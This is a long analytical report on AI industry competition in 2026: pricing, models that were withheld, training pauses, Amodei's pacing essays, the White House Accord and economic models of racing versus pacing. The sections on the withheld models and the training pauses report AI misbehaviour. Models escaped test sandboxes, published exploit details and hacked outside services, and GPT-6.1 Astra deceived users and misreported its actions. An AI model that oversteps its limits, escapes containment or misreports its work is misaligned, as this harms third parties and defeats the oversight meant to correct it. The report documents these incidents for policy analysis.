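| $50 | $7.00 | $15.05 |

The cheap model is better for sorting customer emails, where a mistake costs little, and the expensive one is better for changing a bank's payment software. If next year's cheap model succeeds 85 percent of the time at the same price, the break-even point rises from $9.75 to $39, and much of the work that used to need the best model moves to the cheap one. The leading company then has to offer something better to keep charging $2.

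A company can charge a premium while few others can do the same work. Once several can, buyers choose mainly on price. Competition can therefore shift to price at any given level of ability while companies still race to reach the highest level.

New releases also matter among low-priced models. On OpenRouter, the lead among open-weight models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, then changed again as other Chinese developers released models (Tunguz). Open-weight developers also raise prices when they can offer more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, both built for long agent tasks, won substantial business in July at more than 11 times DeepSeek's average price per token. Vercel found that the two models accounted for all of that month's growth in the open-weight share of spending.

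The four largest frontier developers' share of gateway spending fell from at least 93 percent in June to 89 percent in July, but total spending rose 37 percent, so they still took in roughly 30 percent more than in June. Their individual positions are less secure. Anthropic's share fell from 64 percent in August to about 32 percent in the November report, although Vercel sometimes changes its methods, which could explain part of the fall.

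Tunguz expects the premium for the best model to shrink. Once a model does a valuable job well enough, he argues, large companies will keep using it for that job, and each new flagship will win less business than the last. That would make it harder to recover the cost of training a flagship. Switching on Vercel's gateway doesn't show this yet, but the gateway's customers are the ones most likely to keep switching models. The change would appear first in large companies' long contracts, which gateway data don't include.

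## Withheld models and slowed training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic charge their highest prices for their best models, so holding one back costs them money. Both did so in 2026, and also slowed some of their training. A company that delays a release loses sales but can still use the finished model in its own research, while delaying training postpones the next model for both research and sale.

Companies had occasionally held models back before. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of GPT-2, because it feared people would use the larger ones to spread misinformation. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it until March 2023. According to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei said Anthropic had wanted to avoid starting an arms race, and had probably lost the lead in the consumer market by waiting.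 He thought the world had probably gained a few months in return.

### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Amodei, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general release, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Researchers had also asked an early version to break out of a closed test environment and send one of them a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

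About 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, worked directly with Anthropic in a programme called Project Glasswing. They were to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers could get similar models.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder describes as the first public model of the Mythos class. Ordinary customers had therefore waited about four months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes what Amodei wrote in October about what the company lost by waiting: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He was defending the company against a critic and gave no figure.

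Some evidence suggests that the lead was real, at least in hacking. Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Ordinary customers therefore had to wait for about half of the eight months, from February to October, that Anthropic was ahead of this rival. But Anthropic's own staff could use the model throughout, so the restriction delayed its release without necessarily slowing research.

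### Training pauses after the summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the models were trying to get a high score rather than following a longer-term plan.

OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them case by case under stricter controls. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. At the time, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Forlini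 notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the company had never paused development for safety reasons before, and that other research and product work continued.

The hacking incident was only one reason. On August 7, OpenAI had announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra. That is one level above its earlier models' ability, and it means a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

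OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run resumed on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. The large run had been on hold for more than two weeks, but it was meant for later versions of Astra. OpenAI could therefore still release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after a shorter interval than usual, and the pause was not apparent from its release dates.

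The new monitoring may delay training more than the two-week pause did, because the pause happened only once. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers (running a model rather than updating its parameters). If the company has no spare chips, each 90-day reinforcement-learning run would take 9 days longer if half of its compute is monitored inference, and 18 days longer if all of it is.

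Anthropic disclosed its own pause at about the same time. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The model kept treating its environment as a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic still finished three unreleased models between July and October, so the pause can't have stopped all training for long.

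In late September OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models, after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so at least some training had probably resumed well before then. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but he wanted slowdowns outsiders could predict and verify instead of decisions each company makes as it goes along.

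### The first essay and the antitrust suit

The summer's incidents also led more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei signed it, and in September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

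He also explained why he hadn't supported earlier calls for a pause, such as a 2023 open letter. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he thought an extra year or two of studying it would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement that included authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did.

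The second step is legally difficult because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

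A company can slow down without an agreement, but then it alone loses ground. In late September, the commentator Zvi suggested a middle course between an agreement and slowing down alone. OpenAI had just shelved a model, so he proposed that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released a new Astra or Sol or another company caught up. He advised against announcing or promising this because of the legal risk. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, so the exception applied almost immediately.

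### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on September 28 that it wouldn't, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In tests, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

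Part of this was ordinary quality control. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than its predecessor but overstepped its instructions more. Altman likewise presented the decision as a normal one about a model that wouldn't have served users well.

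The decision also applied only to release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally, and the company hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

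### The White House Accord

On September 29, the day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

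- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly about standards, and the text says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop or release models. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Trump had promised earlier the same day that the government wouldn't restrict AI's growth.

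Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties or means of enforcement and doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. At most, the accord makes a reckless company easier to notice, but it gives no assurance to a company worried about a rival's speed.

### The second essay

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, which set out principles for a law and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if safety work hadn't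 progressed enough by January.

Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* how Anthropic is using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its training and inference teams, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and is cleaning up its training data and reinforcement-learning tasks.

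Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

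The comparison is apt, because the rule has little effect at first and more as AI takes over the research. During the wait, researchers still have the previous model. If the new one would make research s times as fast, then:

- research time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/s)

| How much the new model speeds up research | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
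| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. He assumes, generously, that research stops during each wait. If each generation only doubled the speed of research, the gain would be 42 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to do the same.

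That condition makes commercial sense. If one company waits 90 days alone, its rivals can use their newest models to catch up. If the law makes every company wait, they keep roughly the same order and all have longer to study each model.

The waiting period is one of five principles in the essay. Amodei also wants companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The fifth principle would let the government block the training or deployment of very capable models if safety hasn't kept up.

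In a separate post on the essay, Zvi doubts that the tests and audits would constrain the major companies, since they already test their models before release. He thinks some companies could easily satisfy a rule on risk reports without being more careful. He also reports that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because both companies want to protect their trade secrets.

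### How rivals responded

Some of Amodei's rivals publicly supported his first essay. Altman said that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Only Altman committed his company to anything, and admitting evaluators was the step that would slow development least. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, played down the danger of runaway AI.

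Governments were less receptive than the companies. Trump refused to slow American firms down, and Chinese state media described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's development.

Google kept releasing models. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, leads an index of coding agents (Freedom Bunker). In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Commentators contrasted his statement with Amodei's call for the government to prevent recursive self-improvement.

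The timing doesn't show that Google took advantage of Anthropic's restraint, however. Anthropic's pretraining delay began in November, when at least the first of these models was already out, and Amodei announced it only on November 30. Google must also have started training the models months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagships that November too. The releases do show that September's public agreement on pacing didn't stop any of the three companies from launching products. A better test of Google's reaction will be whether it starts its next large training run sooner, or makes it bigger, now that it knows about Anthropic's delay.

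### Comparing the delays with a typical lead

The best public model has kept its position for a little over 100 days on average since March 2023. The table measures each delay against a 100-day lead.

| Delay | What the company put off | Length | Share of a 100-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models, February to June | General release | About 4 months | About 120% |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models for deployment | 14 days | 14% |
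| OpenAI's largest run, to August 28 | Reinforcement learning | More than 14 days | More than 14% |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Perhaps 20–40% |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A flagship release, until GPT-6.2 Astra | 17–47 days | 17–47% |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining | At least 42 days | At least 42% |
| Anthropic's new waiting period | Use of a new model in capability research | 14 days | At most 14% |
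| Amodei's proposed law | The same, for every frontier developer | 60–90 days | None, if all comply |

The longest delay by far was to a release. The delays to training were shorter, perhaps because a company that trains later also falls behind in research.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A delay of that length also sets Anthropic back further than it used to, because its models now improve as much in six weeks as they did in nearly 12 weeks before October 2025.

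The finished model may be less than six weeks late, though, because a run that starts later can use better methods, as the run-length calculation showed. If methods improve threefold a year, a run that starts 42 days late needs about 12 percent less time to reach the same result. A 90-day run would then take 79 days and finish 31 days late. Anthropic has moved many of its training staff to safety work, so it may not improve its methods that quickly. But the same staff might prevent an incident that would force a longer pause later.

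### What sceptics doubt

Outsiders can't check most of the dates. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it would have started pretraining in November, and companies often postpone large projects for ordinary reasons. Anthropic also expected SpaceX to finish delivering extra computing capacity in December, so a January start might have suited it anyway. OpenAI's restart date of August 28 comes from OpenAI alone. Embedded evaluators could settle these questions if companies let them see training schedules.

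Sceptics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing models. Scripps News notes that the company updated its Mythos and Fable models in the months before it announced its pause. Fable 5.2 had come out earlier in November. Anthropic's flagships have appeared about 59 days apart this year, so the next would have been due around the second week of January. Until then, a pause in releases requires little sacrifice from Anthropic and looks the same as the usual gap between flagships. If another flagship hasn't appeared by March, the pause will be easier to believe.

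The stock listing gives people another reason for suspicion. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, eleven days before the second essay, and some readers had already taken the first essay for marketing ahead of the listing. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the second essay, so investors didn't immediately punish the delay, though it may cost the company in the long run. But the listing can't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, two months before it filed draft papers for the listing, or why it held back Claude in 2022, when it was a small start-up.

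The last objection is that safety rules protect companies that are already ahead. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every frontier lab already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the accord adds nothing to what they already do. If Congress made it law, smaller developers would have to build these from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the labs' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, criticizes Amodei for writing pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it.

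This objection is strong against the accord, which requires almost nothing of its signatories, but weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. A small company well behind the frontier wouldn't have to wait and would have more time to catch up with those that did. Zvi's post also quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. Those positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits, so they are hard to explain if the company only wants protection.

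This evidence suggests that the companies had mixed motives, and that the delays are most credible where they came before the listing or clearly reduced sales, as with Mythos Preview. It doesn't prove that the companies slowed down much.

### Public releases and the real pace of development

A growing number of unreleased models makes it harder for outsiders to judge the speed of AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier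 models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Employees' impressions don't show how large the gap is, but they fit with Anthropic's three unreleased models and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

The measured pace of progress would still be correct if the gap between internal and public models were steady, because the public models would follow the same curve a few months later. It becomes inaccurate when the gap changes. Suppose a company's best internal model doubles in capability every four months, improving eightfold in a year.

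| Release lag over the year | Growth of public models | Doubling time an outsider would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1 month | 8x | 4 months |
| Rises from 1 month to 5 | 4x | 6 months |
| Falls from 5 months to 1 | 16x | 3 months |

The company improves at the same pace in all three rows. In the second row, customers see only eight months' progress during the year, so an outsider would conclude that progress had slowed by a third. In the third row, they see 16 months' progress, so the company would appear to be speeding up.

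The growth of METR's time horizons appeared to plateau during 2026. If the leading companies held their models back for longer over the year, they progressed faster internally than their public releases showed, and caution about releases may partly explain the plateau.

Withholding models also biases the public record. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was unusually capable, so the record was missing the kind of model that would show an acceleration. Long intervals between releases can also have causes other than slower development. In the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had another candidate for release and rejected it.

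Holding back a release can even speed up development. A company short of chips doesn't have to set any aside to serve an unreleased model to customers, so it can use them for training or let its researchers run the new model more. The only delays that clearly slow research are training delays and the waiting period, which limits what a company's own staff can do with a finished model.

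## Economic models of when racing firms slow down

Older economic models of races between firms mostly concern patents. Newer ones add a danger that all the racers share, and can predict when a profit-seeking company would choose to slow down. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimated from company data, so their most important results are the conditions that make firms slow down.

### Close races and clear leads

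In a patent race, several firms pay for research and only the first to succeed gets the patent. Extra effort is worth most when the firms are level. Suppose a firm has one rival, and each month of lead doubles its odds of winning. If the two are level, the firm has a 50 percent chance, and speeding up by a month raises it to 67 percent. If the firm is four months behind, it has a 6 percent chance, and speeding up by a month raises it to only 11 percent. If speeding up by a month costs a tenth of the prize, it is worthwhile only for the level firm.

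Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that in a race with several stages, both firms try harder as the gap narrows, and the leader tries harder than the follower. A clear lead can therefore slow a race, because the follower cuts back and the leader needs less effort to stay in front.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up if they can't leapfrog the leader. A follower that can only catch up step by step has no reason to spend anything, because the leader will notice and speed up in time to stay ahead. A follower keeps trying if one discovery could put it in front.

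AI developers can leapfrog each other. The company with the best public model has changed 12 times since March 2023, so on this theory the companies should keep racing hard. Meta looked like a discouraged follower when it released no frontier model for more than a year, but it came back in July 2026. No patent ends the contest in AI, and a company that loses one round starts the next with most of its staff and chips.

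That could change if the best model speeds up its owner's research so much that no other company can catch up. The race would then ease because one company had won, and that company could choose its own speed.

### When only relative speed pays

Some races reward only being faster than one's rivals. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied one such race in stock trading. Traders can buy the same basket of 500 American shares as a futures contract in Chicago or as a fund in New York. When the price moves in one city, whoever reacts first in the other makes a nearly riskless profit.

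Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of an opportunity of this kind fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Traders became more than ten times faster without reducing the profit, because it depended on how far prices moved, not on how quickly anyone reacted.

One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Light needs about 8 milliseconds for the round trip, so the race on this route has a physical limit, but no economic force would have stopped it sooner. Budish and colleagues proposed reducing the reward for speed. If an exchange collected orders and matched them in an auction every tenth of a second, for example, arriving a thousandth of a second earlier would rarely be worth anything, and traders would have to compete on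 price.

AI companies are in a similar position to traders when they compete for the customers who follow the newest model, since each change of lead brings a new prize. However, shorter leads reduce the reward in AI, but they never did in trading, because a trader needs to be ahead only for an instant. AI progress is also useful in itself, so companies would have some reason to improve their models even if they all moved at the same pace.

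### Stopping before a disaster

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that, unlike the two kinds above, endangers the racers. Two firms advance their technology at a fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Every advance by the leading firm risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk is gone once both firms have stopped.

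A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage by which the next step would raise its profits with the risk of disaster. If the step would raise profits by 5 percent, the firm should take it at a 3 percent risk but stop if the risk is 5 percent or more. The gain is measured relative to current profits because a disaster would destroy all the firm's future profits. In one of the paper's examples, firms in a larger market stop earlier because they already earn good margins, so a further advance adds proportionally less.

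A firm's expected gain also depends on its rival, so the technology goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. It goes no further than a firm would take it if that firm were level with its rival and always believed, wrongly, that the rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates its gain because it expects every step to put it ahead.

In another of the paper's examples, firms compete for market share while the risk grows steadily. A monopolist's profits grow more slowly as its share approaches 100 percent. A firm tied with its rival can still gain market share, so it accepts more risk.

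| Stopping point | Time spent advancing | Disaster rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (monopolist) | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper bound (rivals level) | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The units of time are arbitrary. At these values, Fudenberg and Koh plot an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone) where both firms advance to the upper bound. Competition therefore nearly doubles the time they spend advancing and raises the chance of disaster from 44 to 78 percent. They stop at the upper bound because each can see what the other does. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue.

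This reasoning is weaker if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens. But in the paper's example with constant risk, where a disaster would come after one unit of time on average, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if firms need more than 15 units on average to find out that the other has stopped.

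Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm fears that its rival may never be willing to stop, and news takes two units of time on average to arrive. With the same numbers, both firms race forever in every equilibrium if each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below about 9 percent. Above about 17 percent, endless racing becomes unlikely. If both are willing and each puts the chance at 50 percent, the probability that they race forever is at most 4 percent. Faster detection can make things worse at some levels of trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

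Two assumptions, that stopping is permanent and that it ends the risk, fit AI companies badly. The pauses of 2026 were temporary, and an existing model can still cause harm after training stops. Fudenberg and Koh point out that both assumptions matter. If firms can restart, the upper bound no longer holds. If the risk persists, only its growth can stop the race, because a firm that already faces a high but steady risk doesn't become safer by stopping. Such a firm also has less future profit to protect, so it may race for longer.

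### Racing, pacing or either

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, drops both assumptions. Firms can change their speed at any time, within a range from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Safety improves at a constant speed g, between zero and one. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, even if development has paused. Pacing means advancing at speed g, the same speed as safety, and carries no risk.

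The model uses these quantities:

- α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it races
- β is the rate at which they shrink when its rival races
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits
- λ is the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual risk

If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), and last. For two firms that start level with safety, the value of all future profits, per dollar of current profit, is:

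- both race: 1 ÷ (r + λ − (α − β))
- both pace: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, that is, when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Here λ is the risk that both firms avoid by pacing, and (1 − g)(α − β) is the profit growth they give up.

A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If that firm slows to speed g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, because it alone falls back. Slowing down is worth it only if λ is larger than this amount. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the first cutoff is 0.5 and the second is 1.

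| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, each firm would be 16 percent better off if both paced, but they may still race. In the paper's example, a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows gets 0.3448 by racing. If it paces until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it gets 0.3396, only 1.5 percent less. Even so, a firm that doesn't expect its rival to slow in response has no reason to try pacing.

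The first condition therefore shows when mutual pacing leaves firms at least as well off as mutual racing, but it doesn't show that they will pace. Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so an agreement or a credible public commitment could matter a great deal. Below the first cutoff, voluntary restraint can't last, because each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does.

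Nobody knows which region AI companies are in. Suppose profits grow 20 percent a year when everyone races, and safety research can progress at half the speed of racing. The first cutoff is then 0.09 a year, or about a 9 percent yearly chance of a disaster that ends the companies' profits. If safety research could progress at 80 percent of racing speed, the cutoff would fall to about 4 percent. Faster safety research makes mutual pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth.

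However, the formulas don't work for growth as fast as that of 2026. They only hold when firms discount future profits faster than those profits grow, and Anthropic's revenue had just grown 14-fold in a year. Safety may also already be far behind the companies' progress. In the model, if safety is too far behind, the leader never stops racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

The kind of disaster also matters, because these firms care only about losing their own profits. An accident that cost the public hundreds of billions of dollars but left the responsible firm in business would deter them much less, unless courts made that firm pay.

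### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

So far, each firm in the model can see how capable the other is. An extension adds a release lag, L, which hides a firm's latest progress from its rival. A firm that promised to pace can then race in secret for a time L. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula shows that mutual pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average time to a disaster if the firms race. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest lag is only 0.09 units, about a twentieth of the average time to a disaster at that hazard if they race. Above a hazard of 1, pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

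Companies lengthen this lag when they hold back finished models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. A delay meant to protect the public can make rivals more suspicious about the company's training, since outsiders see less of what the company can do. Embedded evaluators reduce this problem if they can report internal progress to competitors or a regulator, but they would reassure rivals much less if they had to keep everything confidential.

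The extension probably understates how tempting it is to race in secret. In the model, firms gain nothing from a hidden model until they deploy it, but real companies use unreleased models to speed up research. The extension also assumes hidden models are harmless, but OpenAI's models hacked other companies during a test.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to use for making models more capable. Reaching the second milestone earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys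 what all three have.

The period lasts 18 months when the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three and maximises their joint payoff.

The racing speed is an input to this calculation. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and adjusted how strongly the market rewards a head start until they would choose that share. The results therefore show how much companies would slow down under other rules if they raced this fast, but aren't evidence that real companies do.

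| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Research halved at all three | 25% | 22.1 months | 66% |
| Contest for the prize, but each laboratory counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first, but each counts only a third of the risk it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
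| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Halving the share of compute spent on research delays arrival by only about four months, partly because research has diminishing returns: a laboratory has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. Total compute also doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. Even if compute stopped growing, halving the research share would only increase the time to arrival from 18 months to about 25.

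A delay of several years therefore requires an extreme cut in the share of chips used to make models more capable. At 0.06 percent, a company with 100,000 chips could use only 60 of them for this. Such a rule would be very close to a ban, and far beyond anything the companies have proposed.

Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for the later income. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Because it counts only a third of the risk it adds, it needs three times the reduction, or 0.75 points, to make up for the later income. The other 7.5 points make up for the fact that waiting lowers its chance of winning the prize.

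The share of the danger attributed to the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total fall to the level under the common rule. If each laboratory first has to count all the risk it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total fall. The two causes reinforce each other, because a laboratory that ignores most of the risk it adds is freer to chase the prize.

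The result also depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share is between 20 and 69 percent, depending on the order. Below about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing speed, however large the reward for being first. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent, so the calibration works only if the risk is assumed to be considerably higher than that.

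Other parts of the model are closer to what is known about real companies. Anthropic spent at least 66 percent of its computing budget on training, research and internal use, so a 50 percent research share is plausible. The model assumes that a 100-day lead, about as long as real leads have lasted, raises a laboratory's chance of winning modestly, from 33 to 39 percent. But its laboratories choose their research share once and earn nothing from customers during the race. Real companies can react to each other within weeks, and they need income from customers to pay for chips.

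### What would slow the modelled race

One laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

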